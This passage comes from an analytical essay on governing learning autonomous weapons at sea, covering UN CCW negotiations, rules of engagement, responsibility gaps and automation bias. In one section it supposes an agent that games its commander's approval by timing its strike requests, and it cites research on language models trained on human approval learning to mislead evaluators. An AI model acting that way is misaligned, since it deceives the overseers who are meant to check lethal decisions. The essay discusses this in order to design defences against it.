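The December text also prohibits the use of autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. It calls on states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. This partly closes the gap left by the learning clause, because it covers changes to how a weapon makes these decisions as well as changes to its mission parameters. All these provisions apply to weapons that identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator, so they may not cover the patrol vessel's agent while a commander approves each use of force.

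The wording may have changed since. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further version from June 2026, and the group's chair told a UN meeting that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The consensus did not settle the text's legal force. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye stated that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It also opposed using the group's work as a basis for a binding treaty.

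### What states agreed in November 2026

The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and that states will decide afterwards whether it binds them. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel as an opponent of binding rules.

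Support for a treaty has nevertheless grown. By the end of the March session, WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted more than 70 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the rolling text, up from just over 40 at the start. JURIST reports that by November the campaign group Stop Killer Robots listed 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Some observers now want talks outside the CCW, where no single state could block them. Those talks could move faster, but the resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the largest arms producers might stay out.

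Opponents of a new treaty have a serious argument, because humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks whatever technology a force uses, and a treaty that described today's learning methods might soon be obsolete. But existing law doesn't settle when a retrained weapon needs a new review, and developers would need to know this before letting a weapon learn.

### Rules of engagement as regulation

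No government has to wait for Geneva to regulate learning in its own forces. Under Tobias Vestner's proposal to govern military AI through rules of engagement, it could issue limits for a mission and amend them when conditions change. In the style of the Sanremo handbook, such limits might look like this on the patrol vessel:

- The agent may change when it holds or warns, within [limits].
- No change to when the agent asks for force may take effect without the approval of [authority].
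- The agent may add restrictions on force during a mission. Only [authority] may remove them.
- The crew must return to [approved version] if [condition] occurs.

These rules distinguish learning that affects a warning from learning that may lead to deaths. Neither the American directive nor the learning clause in the UN text makes that distinction clearly. Drafters would also have to decide whether learning is allowed or forbidden when the rules don't mention it. If a force applied the handbook's default to learning, an agent could change at sea only in ways that somebody had expressly permitted.

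Rules of engagement can give the people on board precise instructions, which they need more than a treaty. The rules can also be stricter in a crowded strait than in open ocean. But they are weak as public regulation. States classify them, so outsiders cannot check whether a rule on learning exists. The authority that can relax the rule may also be the one under most pressure to win. An order to let an agent learn also cannot replace the Article 36 review.

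### Who is responsible for a learned mistake?

Suppose the agent learns during a voyage that boats with covered decks are often hostile, and the vessel then attacks fishermen who have covered their deck against the rain. The engineers had approved a different policy, and the commander followed the procedure but could not have known what the agent had learned overnight.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are fairly responsible for a machine only if they can adequately predict and control what it does. The maker of a learning machine gives up part of that control to the environment that trains it. In his view, neither the maker nor the operator can then fairly be blamed for what the machine learned, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas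 of responsibility cannot close. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

Arkin replied with a design meant to remove the gap. Before accepting responsibility for a mission, the operator sees the governor's explicit constraints and any changes to them, and so knows what they are answering for. This reply is persuasive for the rules themselves, but the design works by giving up most of the learning that worried Matthias.

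The recognition model can still make a surprising mistake, even if it has learned nothing since leaving port. In that case, the commander is responsible for accepting a known risk. Someone who deploys a model with a measured error rate of one in 1,000 knows that errors will happen, but not which boats they will affect. If the model has changed since the measurement, the commander no longer knows the risk.

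A critic of Matthias can argue that anyone who deploys an unpredictable weapon is responsible for that decision. This is right when the danger was obvious, but less convincing when the tests were good and everyone acted reasonably. A criminal court also usually needs proof of intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. Under the GGE's text, responsibility cannot pass to machines, and states must ensure individual accountability. A state can owe reparation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty, so the gap mainly concerns personal blame. Approving every version before use narrows the gap, because a named person will always have accepted the version that acted.

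### Does a human's approval count as human judgement?

Under the patrol vessel's permission rule, which looks like the safest option, a commander can still approve a request without exercising much judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, and the December text asks states to prevent or reduce it as far as possible.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft and could revise their answers after seeing advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

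This gives some support to the operator training that Directive 3000.09 requires, but it also suggests that a short course, such as one afternoon of instruction, may teach a crew just enough to make them overconfident in the agent. The experiment cannot show whether this happens, because it compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Its participants were also members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake and no chain of command.

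*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports a starker result. Participants had to distinguish enemies from civilians in briefly shown images and decide whether to order a simulated strike. A robot then gave an opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The robot had no record of being right that could explain their trust. However, the images were deliberately hard to remember, and a trained officer with live sensors would have more information.

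This could weaken the permission rule. Suppose a commander judging alone would reject 90% of the agent's mistaken requests. If the commander gives way to the agent in two thirds of those cases, only 30% are rejected, and the share of mistaken requests that get through rises from 10% to 70%.

In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its crew of two. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile. The battery's human crew approved the launch in what they believed was self-defence, but they had about a minute to decide and little independent information with which to dispute the classification. The inquiry also found that the Patriot's rules of engagement were not robust enough to prevent the mistake.

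Human approval is still useful despite these problems. Even the commander who rejects only 30% of mistaken requests prevents some wrongful attacks, and a human may know things that sensors do not detect, such as the content of a radio call from a fishing co-operative. Approval is most useful when the commander has time, sees the raw images as well as the agent's label, and can refuse without having to justify it.

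### An agent that learns what gets approved

Learning adds a problem that none of these experiments covered, because the agent can adapt to the commander. Suppose it earns reward when a request succeeds. It can then improve its score by finding real attackers, or by finding out when the commander tends to agree. Imagine 1,000 doubtful craft, of which 100 are attackers and 900 are fishing boats:

| When the agent asks | Attackers approved | Fishing boats approved | Total approvals |
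|---|---|---|---|
| With ten minutes to decide | 80 | 9 | 89 |
| With thirty seconds to decide | 95 | 90 | 185 |

In this invented example, requesting approval late doubles the number of approvals and multiplies the wrongful ones by ten. An agent rewarded for approvals will learn to ask late, even without any intention to deceive, because late requests earn more reward. The patrol vessel can still appear to follow all three of its rules, since a commander approved each attack and the recognition software had labelled each boat an attacker.

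Evidence for this effect comes from language models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), trained models on human approval and asked people with limited time to judge the answers. The training, which included no instruction to mislead, made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task.

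Designers can remove the most direct incentive to win approval by giving no reward for it. The agent still has an indirect incentive if an approved attack speeds up the convoy and the agent earns reward for speed. Designers can also fix when the agent must ask and what the commander sees, so that the agent controls neither. In exercises, testers could insert requests they know to be wrong and count how many the commander approves. Airport security services test their staff in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. If the commander approves a larger share of wrong requests after an update, the agent may have learned to persuade.

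For the same reason, testers should evaluate the agent and the commander together. A new version that labels boats as accurately as the old one can still cause more wrongful attacks if it consults the commander at worse moments.

### The cost of leaving an error in place

The strongest argument against strict review is that delaying a correction can also kill people. Suppose engineers discover that the fleet's recognition model mistakes a local type of fishing boat for an attack craft, causing one wrongful attack every 100 days on average. They have a correction ready, but the review takes 180 days. If nothing else changes, the expected number of wrongful attacks during the review is 1.8. A commander who knows about the fault and keeps using the model may also breach the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, so an approved version is not always legally preferable to a better one.

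Reviewers can reply that rushing a correction is also risky. If a rushed correction has a 10% chance of introducing a fault that causes a wrongful attack every ten days, and nobody notices the fault for 180 days, the expected number of wrongful attacks is again 1.8, so on these figures neither rushing nor waiting is clearly better. Shortening the review to two weeks would cut the expected number of wrongful attacks during the wait to 0.14, which is a good reason to hire more testers and to agree in advance on which corrections qualify for a fast review.

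The fleet can also block force against boats of that type on the day it discovers the fault, which is better than keeping the faulty version in full use. Removing an action cannot cause a wrongful attack, so the engineers then have time to test the correction properly. This works less well if real attackers use the same type of boat, since merchant crews may die while the agent holds fire. In that case, the commander can take the decision away from the agent altogether and rely on their own crew to identify boats until the new version is ready, provided the crew can still do this without the agent.
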